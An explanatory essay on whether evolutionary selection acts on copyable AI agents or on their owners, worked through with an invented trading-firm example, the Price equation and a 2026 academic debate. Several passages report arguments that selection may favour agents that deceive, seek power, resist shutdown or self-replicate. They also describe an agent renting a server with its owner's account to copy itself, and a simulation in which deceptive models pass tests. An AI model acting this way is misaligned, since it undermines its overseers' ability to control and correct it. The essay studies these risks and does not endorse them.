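# Copyable AI agents and their owners: which one does selection act on?

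## What is copied when an AI agent is copied, and what a unit of selection is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a brokerage account. Its owner is the person or organisation whose instructions it serves. Anyone with access to an agent's files can make one or a thousand exact copies of it almost at once. An owner, by contrast, is mortal and passes on a way of doing business to heirs, partners and employees slowly and with many changes.

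Biologists and philosophers of biology have argued for decades over which things, such as genes, organisms or groups, natural selection acts on. Whatever it acts on is called the unit of selection. The same question arises when firms that use AI agents compete and some grow while others shrink. Selection may act on the agents, on their owners, or on both together. If it acts on the owners, they are to their agents roughly what breeders are to their livestock. The question arises even if no agent rebels, and it is clearest when every agent is obedient, meaning that it does what its owner instructs and intends, because disobedience then can't explain any of the results.

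### Two trading firms

Suppose Anna and Boris each own a small trading firm. Each firm starts with ten brokerage accounts, each run by a copy of the firm's agent. Anna's agents trade rarely and sell losing positions early, while Boris's agents trade often and tend to hold losing positions. Both owners have given the same instruction once: reinvest the profits, and open another account with another copy of the agent whenever the profits will pay for one. An instruction that stays in force without renewal is a standing mandate.

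Suppose the number of accounts grows by 20% a quarter at Anna's firm and by 5% at Boris's. After two years Anna has about 43 accounts and Boris about 15, so her share of the total has risen from a half to roughly three quarters, though neither owner has done anything in the meantime. Something about Anna's firm has become more common, but it is hard to say whether it is her judgement and habits or the files her agents run on.

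Standing mandates already exist in software. Owners who use OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs persistent agents, can grant an agent "permanent operating authority" over a recurring job, according to its documentation page *Standing orders*. The owner writes down what the agent may do, what triggers the job, which steps need human sign-off, and when to stop and ask. In one example, the owner reviews every social media post for thirty days, then gives standing approval. The legal parallel is a trustee, whose duty applies continuously, not only when instructed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*. OpenClaw's documentation advises owners to start with narrow authority and widen it as trust builds, so Anna's mandate is broader than it recommends.

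Where the mandate is stored matters for selection. The recommended place is AGENTS.md, a text file that the program loads in every session, so anyone who copies the agent's files also copies the mandate. Each new account at Anna's firm therefore starts with an agent that already has the instruction to open more accounts.

### What makes up a configuration

An agent's configuration is everything that can be copied and that distinguishes it from other agents: the model version, instructions, identity files, memory and tools. OpenClaw is a convenient example because its agents are mostly plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files in the agent's home folder, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the program, reports that the choice of model is stored in a separate settings file.

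| Part | What it holds | Who else has the same |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The weights that produce every response | Every customer of the model company |
| OpenClaw program | Code that loads the files, runs tools and wakes the agent on schedule | Every OpenClaw user |
| Settings file | Model provider and version, location of the folder | Many owners make the same choice of model |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules and standing orders | Particular to the owner |
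| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone and boundaries; name and emoji | Particular to the owner |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Particular to the owner |
| MEMORY.md, daily logs | Lasting facts and decisions; notes on each day | Particular to the owner |
| Skills folder | Written procedures for particular tasks | Anyone who has installed the same skill |

The parts of an AI agent that all users share are far larger than the parts unique to that agent. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying their own files, puts the files that make one OpenClaw agent unique at about 50 KB. OpenClaw's default limits suggest a similar size, since it passes at most 60,000 characters of the main files to the model, or roughly 60 KB of English text. The essay assumes that a large model has 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights take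 up one terabyte, 20 million times the size of the identity files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the identity files would take about 0.04 seconds to upload and the weights more than nine days. An owner who reaches the model over the internet never has to move the weights.

In one experiment, changing a short text file affected the length of agents' posts and comments far more than changing the model did. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents. Four agents differed from a control agent only in the persona file SOUL.md, four only in the underlying model, and four only in the operating rules. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across the persona files, and from 92 to 216 words across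 five models, including the control agent's. Part of the range across persona files was by design, because the tersest agent had instructions to speak rarely. Each condition also had only one agent, and word counts don't measure success.

Designers disagree about which parts of an agent its descendants should inherit. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's heritable "body" consists of its code, tools, skills, policies and tests, while its memories, credentials and history stay private to it. An OpenClaw owner who copies an agent's whole folder passes on its memory as well. If one of Anna's agents loses money on thinly traded shares and writes the lesson into MEMORY.md, a copy of the whole folder starts with that lesson, but a copy of the body alone lacks it unless someone has turned it into a skill. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes the inheritance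 of learned improvements as Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life.

Neither kind of copy includes the keys to Anna's brokerage. OpenClaw keeps credentials outside the folder and warns owners not to store secrets in its backups. A new copy therefore cannot trade until Anna, or an agent with her authority, gives it access to an account.

### Copies and subagents

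A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes background runs, each in its own session, that report their results to the agent that started them. Subagents can start further subagents, down to a depth the owner sets. One of Anna's trading agents might start five of them to read five companies' accounts, and all five runs might end within minutes. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined the June 2026 version of OpenClaw, subagents that run under the parent's identity work on the same files in the parent's folder. These subagents are temporary additional runs of the same configuration.

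A full copy of an agent has its own folder. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a minimal example. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a hosting service. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw on it, transfers its persona files and starts the new agent. The two agents have the same personality, but each can add to its own memory, so they may become different. The essay predicts that such copying will lead to evolution, but that claim needs its own argument. For measuring what becomes more common, Anna's 43 accounts count as 43 copies. Subagents that start and stop during a trading day do not add to that number, although anything they write into the shared files can reach every later copy.

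### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The individuals in a population must vary, the variants must differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, and those differences must be heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations have offspring who also contribute more. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's formulation perhaps the most commonly cited.

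Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission can satisfy them as well as genes can. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, natural selection is already occurring. Likewise, Anna's share of the accounts can rise even if she and Boris never trade against each other or want the same customer.

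In the example, configurations meet Lewontin's conditions. Anna's and Boris's files differ, the accounts that run on them multiply at different rates, and a copy of the faster-growing configuration also grows fast. But owners may meet the conditions too. Anna and Boris differ in judgement, their firms grow at different rates, and a successor whom Anna trains will run the firm somewhat as she did. The successor resembles Anna less closely than a copied file resembles the original, and training a successor takes far longer than copying a file, but the third condition requires only a correlation. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not determine which of the two selection acts on.

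Selection can act at two levels at once, with opposite results. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutation called red affects hereditary particles outside the cell nucleus. Inside a mould that has both kinds of particle, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and increase, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection therefore favours the mutant among particles but the normal type among whole moulds. A candidate unit of selection drops out if it does not vary. If Anna and Boris ran identical files, there could be no selection among configurations between their firms, however heavily both firms depended on the files.

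### Replicators and interactors

Part of the long argument about units of selection arose because the phrase "unit of selection" covered two roles. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) recounts the history. Richard Dawkins argued in 1976 that the units must be genes, because an organism in a sexual species is a unique combination that soon disappears, while a gene can be selected over many generations. Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection never acts directly on a single gene, only on a whole organism. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull proposed separate words for the two roles. A replicator, in Dawkins's broad definition, is "anything of which copies are made"; Hull's own version requires that it pass on its structure largely intact. An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that determines which replicators leave more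 copies, depending on whether it succeeds or fails.

Moths show why both terms are needed. When soot darkened the trees of industrial regions, dark moths became more common than pale ones. Birds eat whole moths, so the moth is the interactor. Individual moths die, but the gene for dark wings is copied into later generations, so the gene is the replicator. The questions "What competes?" and "What is copied?" therefore have different answers.

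In Anna's firm the configuration is plainly a replicator. The interactor is harder to identify. In one respect it is the individual account, since an account that loses all its money closes while the others carry on. But lenders, regulators and clients deal with the firm as a whole, including Anna's capital, licence and reputation, and if the firm goes bankrupt all 43 copies stop together. To that extent the firm is like the moth and the configuration is like the gene. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar division in a simulation. Its "genotype" is a user's choice of AI model and high-level direction. Users with poor results tend to adopt the genotype of a more successful peer, so genotypes spread and vanish while the users remain.

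A configuration can be a replicator without being able to copy itself. Godfrey-Smith notes that Lewontin objected to calling genes self-replicating because a complex machinery of proteins makes the copies. A text file can't copy itself either, so Anna, or a script or agent, has to copy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out two of Dawkins's distinctions that apply well to AI agents. DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator, the potential ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, whereas DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead end. Anna's folder of files is like the DNA in the egg, and whatever a subagent holds only in its own short session is like the DNA in the wing. Dawkins also separated active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which do not. A rule in Anna's files about selling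 losing positions early is active. The emoji in IDENTITY.md is presumably close to passive, although it will end up in exactly as many accounts as the rule.

### Swapping the owners

The unit of selection among owners and agents is the entity whose heritable differences explain what becomes more common. Biologists have no generally accepted procedure for finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two leading statistical methods, the Price equation and contextual analysis, each fail to separate the causes properly in some kinds of selection. Owners and configurations are easier to separate than moths and genes, however, because Boris could run Anna's files.

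That suggests a test in which we vary the owner while holding the configuration fixed, then vary the configuration while holding the owner fixed. The unit of selection is the owner or the configuration, whichever better predicts what is more common in the next period. The table gives invented growth rates, in accounts per quarter, for three possible results.

| Who runs which files | The configuration decides | The owner decides | The match decides |
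|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with Anna's files | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boris with Boris's files | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Anna with Boris's files | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Boris with Anna's files | 20% | 5% | 0% |

An observer of the market would see only the upper two rows, which are the same in every column, so the swaps are needed to tell the cases apart. If the configuration determines success, Anna's files spread no matter who holds them. If the owner determines it, Anna would have prospered with any files. If the match determines it, neither the owner nor the files alone is a useful predictor, and selection acts on the pair. Real figures would fall between the columns.

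Observing agents without swapping their owners is a poor way to separate the agent's influence from the owner's, because owners shape their agents. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared their writing on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they did randomly chosen users, even when the owners had written no public description for them. The researchers could not see the private configuration files, so explicit instructions may explain some of the resemblance, but they attribute much of it to everyday use. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an informal account from a university research group, similarly describes a new agent as generic and a week-old agent as thoroughly adapted to its surroundings.

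After a swap, Boris gets any of Anna's habits that have settled into the files, and these are counted as part of the configuration. This is correct, because the habits are now copied with the files. Capital, licences, access to accounts and the decisions the owner still makes in person are not copied that way, so they still count as the owner's. Boris's habits will also start to settle into the files, so the comparison has to be quick or the files have to stay frozen. Wilson and colleagues froze the persona file by giving no agent permission to rewrite its own. Their design is a working model for the half of the test that varies the configuration, but they did not vary the owner, and they measured talk rather than growth.

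Any result depends on how much the owners and configurations in the comparison vary. If every firm runs nearly the same files, owners will appear decisive, and the reverse is true if the owners are all alike. A difference between owners also counts towards selection among owners only if it lasts after they leave. If Anna's flair is lost when she retires, it will have explained a few good years, but later periods will not inherit it.

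### Why displaced does not mean disobeyed

If the swaps come out as in the column where the configuration decides, the agents have displaced the owners as the unit of selection. This can happen without any agent disobeying its owner. Each of Anna's 43 agents carries out her mandate exactly, and Anna is richer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question of who benefits from selection as separate from the questions of what interacts with the environment and what replicates. Godfrey-Smith doubts that there is any fact about an "ultimate" beneficiary beyond the facts about what survived and multiplied.

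Disobedience can also occur without displacement. If an agent ignores Boris's instructions and gambles away his capital, its configuration becomes rarer. Obedience is a relation between one owner and one agent, whereas displacement depends on whether, across a whole population of firms, an observer can learn more from the owners or from the files about which strategies will be common next quarter. Anna could therefore get exactly what she asked for every quarter, even though anyone else with the same files and the same mandate would have ended up with the same 43 accounts.

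## The view that selection shifts to the agents

As owners hand more of their work to agents, the files may matter more and the owners less. On this view, Anna still owns her 43 accounts, but an observer would learn more about why there are 43 from reading her folder than from interviewing her. Some defenders of the view also expect selection to produce agents that work against people, but most steps in the argument hold even if the agents obey.

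### Selection among models in use

Selection already affects which AI systems stay in use. Customers switch to models that do a job well or cheaply, and developers improve the models that sell and withdraw those that few people choose. The writer Sarah Constantin, whom the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, compares this with the selection that shaped human brains. In her account, people and markets build the models and determine which of them "survive" in use.

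*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, describes a similar case among web browsers. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by preventing users from removing it, but pages increasingly failed to work in it, people left, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft outlived its browser, and Chrome's technology spread into a product that Google does not own, so in both cases the product's fate differed from its owner's.

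*The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, agrees that the market weeds out unsuccessful AI systems and keeps the best, and disputes only his inference that the survivors will be selfish. But survival in a market doesn't show that products replace their owners as the thing that competition selects. Car models come and go too, and nobody thinks that cars have replaced carmakers in this way. Unlike a car, though, an agent also makes many of the decisions that its owner's growth depends on.

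### The argument with obedient agents

Anna's mandate is to achieve growth from reinvested profits, and she leaves the trading to her agents because she has them to spare her those decisions. The choices that set her growth rate therefore come from the agents' files. If she ordered every trade herself, those choices would come from her, and swapping the files would make little difference.

Obedience is a problem for the view where owners want different things, because the same files should then produce different results for different owners. But trading firms mostly want profit, and Boris has given the same instruction as Anna. When every agent faithfully tries to achieve the same result, the remaining differences come from how well each configuration does so and from what the owners still contribute themselves, such as capital.

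The Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a property is, shows what happens next. Let z be 1 for an account whose agent sells losing positions early and 0 for any other account. Let w be the number of accounts that each account turns into by the next quarter. A bar marks an average, Cov the covariance, and E the average over all accounts. The change in the average of z is then:

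Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

The first term of the Price equation measures whether accounts with the property multiply faster than the rest. The second measures how far the property changes between an account and its copies, and is zero when copying is exact. Neither term includes whether an account obeys its owner. At the start, half the accounts are Anna's, which sell early and multiply by w = 1.2 per quarter, and half are Boris's, which don't sell early and multiply by w = 1.05. Dividing the covariance of w with selling early, 0.0375, by the average w, 1.125, gives 0.033, so the share of accounts that sell early rises from 50% to 53.3% in one quarter.

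The calculation also gives no reason to credit the files rather than the owner, because z could stand for "belongs to Anna" and give the same result. The second term differs between the two when Anna retires. The files pass to the next account unchanged, but her successor will share only some of her habits. If the advantage came from her habits, the second term becomes negative and cancels part of the gain.

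Growth also changes which owners' ends prevail, even when no agent thwarts its owner. Suppose a third owner, Clara, runs a copy of Anna's files and starts with as many accounts as Anna, but tells her agents not to buy shares in arms makers. Her agents obey, and this lowers her growth from 20% to 18% a quarter. After ten years, Anna has about twice as many accounts as Clara, because new accounts depend on profit, whatever ends an owner gave up to earn it. Clara does differ from Anna as an owner, as a defender of owners can reply, but once her rule is in AGENTS.md, it is copied with the files and slows growth equally for anyone who runs them and leaves it in place.

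Within a single firm, an owner who chooses configurations by their results also copies their other traits. In a simulation of AI models under testing, Eicher (2026) found that deceptive beliefs could still become fixed in the population when the correlation between test accuracy and true value was 0.8. Deception fell significantly only when he combined evaluators that improved, tests that adapted, and mutation. Better testing can therefore help, but a good fixed test is not enough. Although deceptive models are not obedient, the same gap between score and value also lets through differences unrelated to deception. If Anna's most profitable files also contain a preference for mining shares that played no part in their success, every new account will have it.

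Owners also die, retire and change their minds. Suppose two owners run the same files from ten accounts each, and each owner's number of accounts grows by 20% a quarter. After a year both have about 21 accounts, and one decides she has enough and cancels the instruction to expand. Two years later she still has 21 and the other has 89, so about four in five accounts still have the instruction. The same happens if an owner dies and the heirs leave the instruction in place. Over time, the growing accounts are increasingly those whose owners do not interfere.

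This last step can also support the opposite view, because an owner who cancels a mandate changes what spreads. If owners cancel often, and for reasons their successors share, the owners' character explains part of the outcome. The view that selection shifts to the agents holds only if cancellation is rare or depends on moods and events that do not carry over to the next owner.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

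Hendrycks goes beyond displacement, arguing that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply.

He restates Lewontin's conditions as variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects variation because many useful agents are more likely than a single all-powerful one, and because users need different things. Militaries will want agents for defence, and corporations will want agents that maximise profit. Diversity also makes a population more robust, just as planting several kinds of seed protects a farmer against a single disease. Retention requires only that each generation resemble the one before. Developers can copy an agent, adjust it, or train a new one with architectures and data that worked before, and agents can imitate other agents.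 Fitness differs because users adopt some agents more than others.

Owners also meet Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks compares AI systems with humans in general. His argument from those conditions therefore does not show whether a firm or its files better predicts the firm's growth. He mainly adds a prediction about which traits will spread.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then readier to mate, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become less common. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. Such an AI may still be perfectly obedient to the firm that installed it.

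Firms and governments fear falling behind competitors. Hendrycks imagines a company that starts by checking its agent's work closely. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save time. Later it gives the agent open-ended tasks, access to bank accounts and control over other agents. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. Some firms will also set looser limits, telling their agents not to get caught breaking the law rather than not to break it, which gives those agents more options whenever breaking the law would help them. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves from shutdown to do better still.

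*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a shorter version of the argument, which includes the less obvious case of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but harder-to-interpret successors. Such help reduces human control even if the developers asked for it.

| Step in the argument | Does it work with obedient agents? |
|---|---|
| Agents vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates | Yes |
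| Firms delegate more because their rivals do | Yes, since the owners make this decision |
| An agent takes over a person's job | Yes, if its owner wanted that |
| An agent with looser legal limits outgrows a stricter one | Yes, if its owner set the looser limits |
| An agent helps to build successors that people understand less well | Yes, if the developers asked for its help |
| An agent spreads because it only appears useful | No, because its owner intended it to be useful |
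| An agent manipulates its overseers or resists shutdown | No |

The steps that work with obedient agents are enough to change what spreads, and some could seriously harm workers or the public. But they do not establish Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. For that, deception and the pursuit of power must help agents spread even after owners have had a chance to delete the agents that practise them. The lions that killed cubs had no owners who could remove them.

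Hendrycks also holds that natural selection depends on competition, so unprecedented global coordination could stop it. But selection does not require competition, and a truce between Anna and Boris would not have changed their growth rates. To stop selection, an agreement would have to limit copying or change which configurations people copy.

### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think reaching evolvability may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence, because evolution could then add further complexity by itself.

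A system is evolvable when people or programs can copy its parts, change them, and keep the versions that do better. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' summary of the paper, reports that this already happens with several parts of AI systems. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use repeated variation and selection to improve the prompts that guide a model's reasoning. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

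Müller and colleagues expect this evolution to be much faster than biological evolution. Living things depend mostly on random mutation, whereas an AI system can write a learned improvement into the files or weights that its successors inherit. A language model can also reason about which change is likely to help, and draw on large libraries of public code to make it. A lineage of agents could therefore make improvements in days that would take a lineage of animals many generations. This speed complicates the comparison with owners, because a configuration that changes quickly is no longer an exact copy of its ancestor. The second term of the Price equation is then no longer zero, though it can be positive if the changes are improvements.

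Useful functions can also move between lineages. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and The Brighter Side of News reports that the paper compares this to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a model does, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. OpenClaw agents can share skill folders in the same way. If Boris installs Anna's skill for reading company accounts, the skill spreads without the rest of her configuration. The property that best explains which accounts multiply may then belong to one skill rather than to a whole agent. That would make "the agent" a loose name for what selection acts on, but selection still wouldn't act on Anna, because her skill spreads without her.

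The paper's main distinction is between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario. In the first, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, as they do with crops and livestock. In the second, nobody sets the criteria, and the variants that persist and spread in an open environment become common. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less dangerous and place most current methods there, but they see self-improving coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards the ecosystem scenario. They cite artificial worlds such as Tierra and Avida as examples of evolution without a breeder.

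Two arguments in the paper suggest that breeders can lose control. First, larger fruit or more milk does not help a plant or a cow escape its breeder, but selecting AI for cognitive ability narrows the cognitive gap that lets humans control it. Second, different people and organisations may select for different traits. A developer may favour docile models, but platforms may then favour whatever holds users' attention, and markets may favour early release over safety. Boudry, who quotes both passages, answers that many human selectors are still breeders, like the farmers who together produced medieval crop varieties. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues maintain that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testing examines only behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures.

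Anna's firm does not fit neatly into either scenario. She is a breeder because she chose the criterion, profit, and can stop the copying whenever she likes. But she has done nothing since making that choice, and the market has determined which accounts earn enough to pay for another copy. Under the displacement argument, her inaction matters more than her legal power to act, whereas for Müller and colleagues the danger begins when that power fails. Their central recommendation is therefore to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, says must be "absolute and complete".

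The paper's title refers to a "major transition" in evolution, an idea that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in a 1995 book. Major transitions are reorganisations of life that create new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular animals and plants. There have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). Müller and colleagues see early signs of another transition in AI. Systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges provide a new form of heredity, and teams of agents have begun to work as larger units. They also say that AI has not crossed two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

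The obedient version of the displacement argument does not need either threshold. Anna pays for the servers, and her configuration can spread through the market without becoming more complex. Müller and colleagues' reply cites evidence that AI systems can copy themselves without permission, but this is relevant to the ecosystem scenario and hardly to Anna's firm, where she approves every copy in advance. The idea of a transition may even count against the view that selection shifts to the agents, because if individuals merge into larger units, the new unit could be a firm that contains both Anna and her agents.

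### What the view needs if every agent obeys

The argument rests on seven premises, with disobedience, self-copying and superhuman intelligence set aside. One is a definition, one is partly a technical fact, and the other five are claims about firms and owners that evidence could refute.

| Premise | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of selection is whatever has the heritable differences that explain what spreads | Definition | A better account of selection |
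| Owners in the same market ask for much the same results | Empirical | Firms with the same files grow at different rates because their owners want different things |
| Configurations differ in ways that affect growth | Empirical | Rival firms with different files grow equally fast |
| An advantage in the files survives copying and a change of owner | Exact copying is a technical fact; the rest is empirical | Anna's files do badly for Boris |
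| Results determine which configurations owners copy | Empirical | Owners often turn down profitable configurations for other reasons |
| Owners seldom cancel or rewrite their mandates | Empirical | Owners review mandates every quarter and change many of them |
| Advantages that depend on the owner fade sooner than advantages in the files | Empirical | Firms keep a founder's edge for decades, while good files soon stop working |

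There is little direct evidence on growth to test these premises. The Moltbook experiment makes it plausible that short files affect profits, but none of its agents was trying to make a profit. The biologists' argument has a similar gap. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but point out that regulators will find it hard to use without measurable thresholds.

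Exact copying preserves the files but not their success, and the premise about fading advantages is easy to overrate because the copies seem permanent. A trading rule can stop working when the market changes or other firms discover it, and all 43 copies will keep applying it. The model company can also withdraw the model the files were tuned on. Someone has to notice and write a better rule. If that is usually Anna, using judgement that her rivals lack and her successor can learn, the accounts' growth will be due to her after all. If her agents do the rewriting, and would do it as well for Boris, the advantage stays in the files.

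## The view that owners keep control as breeders do

If Anna herself notices that a trading rule has stopped working and writes a better one, her agents are more like a herd she is improving than rivals that have displaced her. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this comparison in *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they think this reveals little about what the systems will become, since lapdogs and wolves both meet them.

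### More and less Darwinian processes

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith added a scale to Lewontin's yes-or-no conditions. He described a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are features that populations can have to different degrees. Populations that score high on most dimensions are paradigm cases of natural selection, and those that score low are marginal cases.

Boudry and Friederich give several marginal cases. Most computer viruses multiply at different rates but never mutate. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and their other cells. Empires grow at different rates without clearly producing offspring. The table applies the dimensions they discuss to Anna's configuration.

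| Dimension | Paradigm case | Anna's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Exact, so variants appear only when someone edits the files |
| Specialised reproduction | Some parts reproduce and others do not | Fairly clear, since a copy inherits the folder but not a subagent's session |
| Smoothness | Small changes have small effects on success | Uneven, since deleting one "not" from a rule could ruin an account |
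| Source of success | The individual's own features | The files, but also Anna's capital and licence |
| Route of inheritance | From parents only | Mixed, since Boris can install one of Anna's skills |
| Direction | Nobody plans the changes or the selection | Anna chose the criterion, and she or a language model writes the changes |

A high score for copying fidelity isn't always better. The enzymes that copy DNA make about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce the rate to around one in ten billion or less. The few errors that remain supply new variants. Digital copying makes almost no errors, so Boudry and Friederich ask where the variants in AI evolution will come from. If designers write them on purpose, the process is less Darwinian.

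They consider direction the most important dimension. Aircraft engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to rule out many designs without building them, and can make large design changes that natural selection would rarely make. Foresight can guide which variants arise, which survive, or both, and the authors give more weight to survival. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations but still decide which plants to keep.

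Selection does not necessarily act on owners just because configurations score low. Anna's firm is also a marginal case, because it grows without producing offspring, much as an empire does. The breeder view requires that owners' choices explain what spreads, but it does not require owners to be good replicators.

### Why bred AI need not become selfish

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. He described methodical selection, in which people deliberately breed for a trait, then unconscious selection, in which they merely keep the animals they like best, and then natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover all three, but the results differ because a breeder can favour traits that would be useless or harmful in the wild.

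Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Many dog breeds became docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so severe competition to reproduce favoured unselfish behaviour.

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on two meanings of "natural selection". He establishes that AI systems will meet Lewontin's broad conditions, then predicts the selfish traits that arise when nobody guides the process. In an appendix, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little to the theory, but say it is crucial for predicting traits. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing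 in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not override what each developer wants. They say flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. These differences make regulation harder, but in their view do not create a pressure towards selfishness.

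Their conclusion is limited in two ways. An army could breed highly lethal AI while fully controlling its reproduction, so "domesticated" does not mean safe. The authors would also expect many of the dangers Hendrycks describes if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision.

### Obedient agents as tools and extended phenotypes

When agents obey, the breeder view explains Anna's 43 accounts simply. She set the criterion, profit, and she can stop the copying. The accounts multiplied because she wanted them to, just as ploughs become common because farmers want their fields ploughed.

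A closer comparison is the extended phenotype, Dawkins's term for the effects of genes outside the body that carries them. A beaver's genes affect the dam it builds, and a good dam helps those genes spread. On the breeder view, Anna's agents are likewise an effect of Anna, and selection acts on her through what they do.

The comparison has two weak points. First, a dam counts as an extended phenotype because the beaver's offspring inherit the genes that led it to build the dam. Anna would have to pass on something that plays the role of those genes, such as a way of choosing agents that her successor can learn. Second, dams do not produce more dams. A beaver that takes over another's dam gains a pond, but its young do not inherit the builder's genes. If Boris takes over Anna's folder, he can make a thousand copies of the agent without learning anything from her. The term "extended phenotype"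 therefore fits the writing of the files better than their later spread.

Anna's power to stop the copying helps explain why profitable files spread in her firm, but it cannot explain why her accounts outnumber Boris's, because he has the same power and set the same criterion. Suppose two farmers both breed for milk, and one herd improves faster because it began with better cows. The farmers' goal explains why milk yield rose in both herds, and the cows' genes explain why it rose faster in one. Breeders decide which traits to breed for, but the cattle are still what changes under selection.

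Owners can still differ in how well they breed. Suppose a trading rule earns enough for an owner's accounts to grow in number by 20% a quarter for two years, then goes stale and supports only 5%. Two owners start with ten accounts each and identical files. One writes an equally good new rule as soon as the old one fails, and the other changes nothing. After four years, the first has about 185 accounts and the second about 64, a difference that their starting files would not have predicted. If the first owner can teach her judgement, selection between the two firms favours a heritable difference between owners.

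That result depends on who writes the new rule. Boudry and Friederich's scale measures how much foresight steers a process, whoever supplies it. They point out that AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, which would not be blind selection either. When an obedient agent revises its own files because Anna told it to, the process is also far from blind, but the agent does much of the breeder's work.

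### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, criticised the comparison with domestication as false reassurance. Boudry responded in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette ran a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In July the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published "Domesticated, not feral", a letter in which he condensed the essay, along with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

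They first objected that the comparison depends on central control. Anyone can easily copy and modify an open model or an agent template, so many users, hobbyists and competitors affect what spreads. They consider this closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry points out that medieval crops also had many breeders, and adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, as the variety of dogs shows. This should make it less likely that AI systems all converge on one selfish type.

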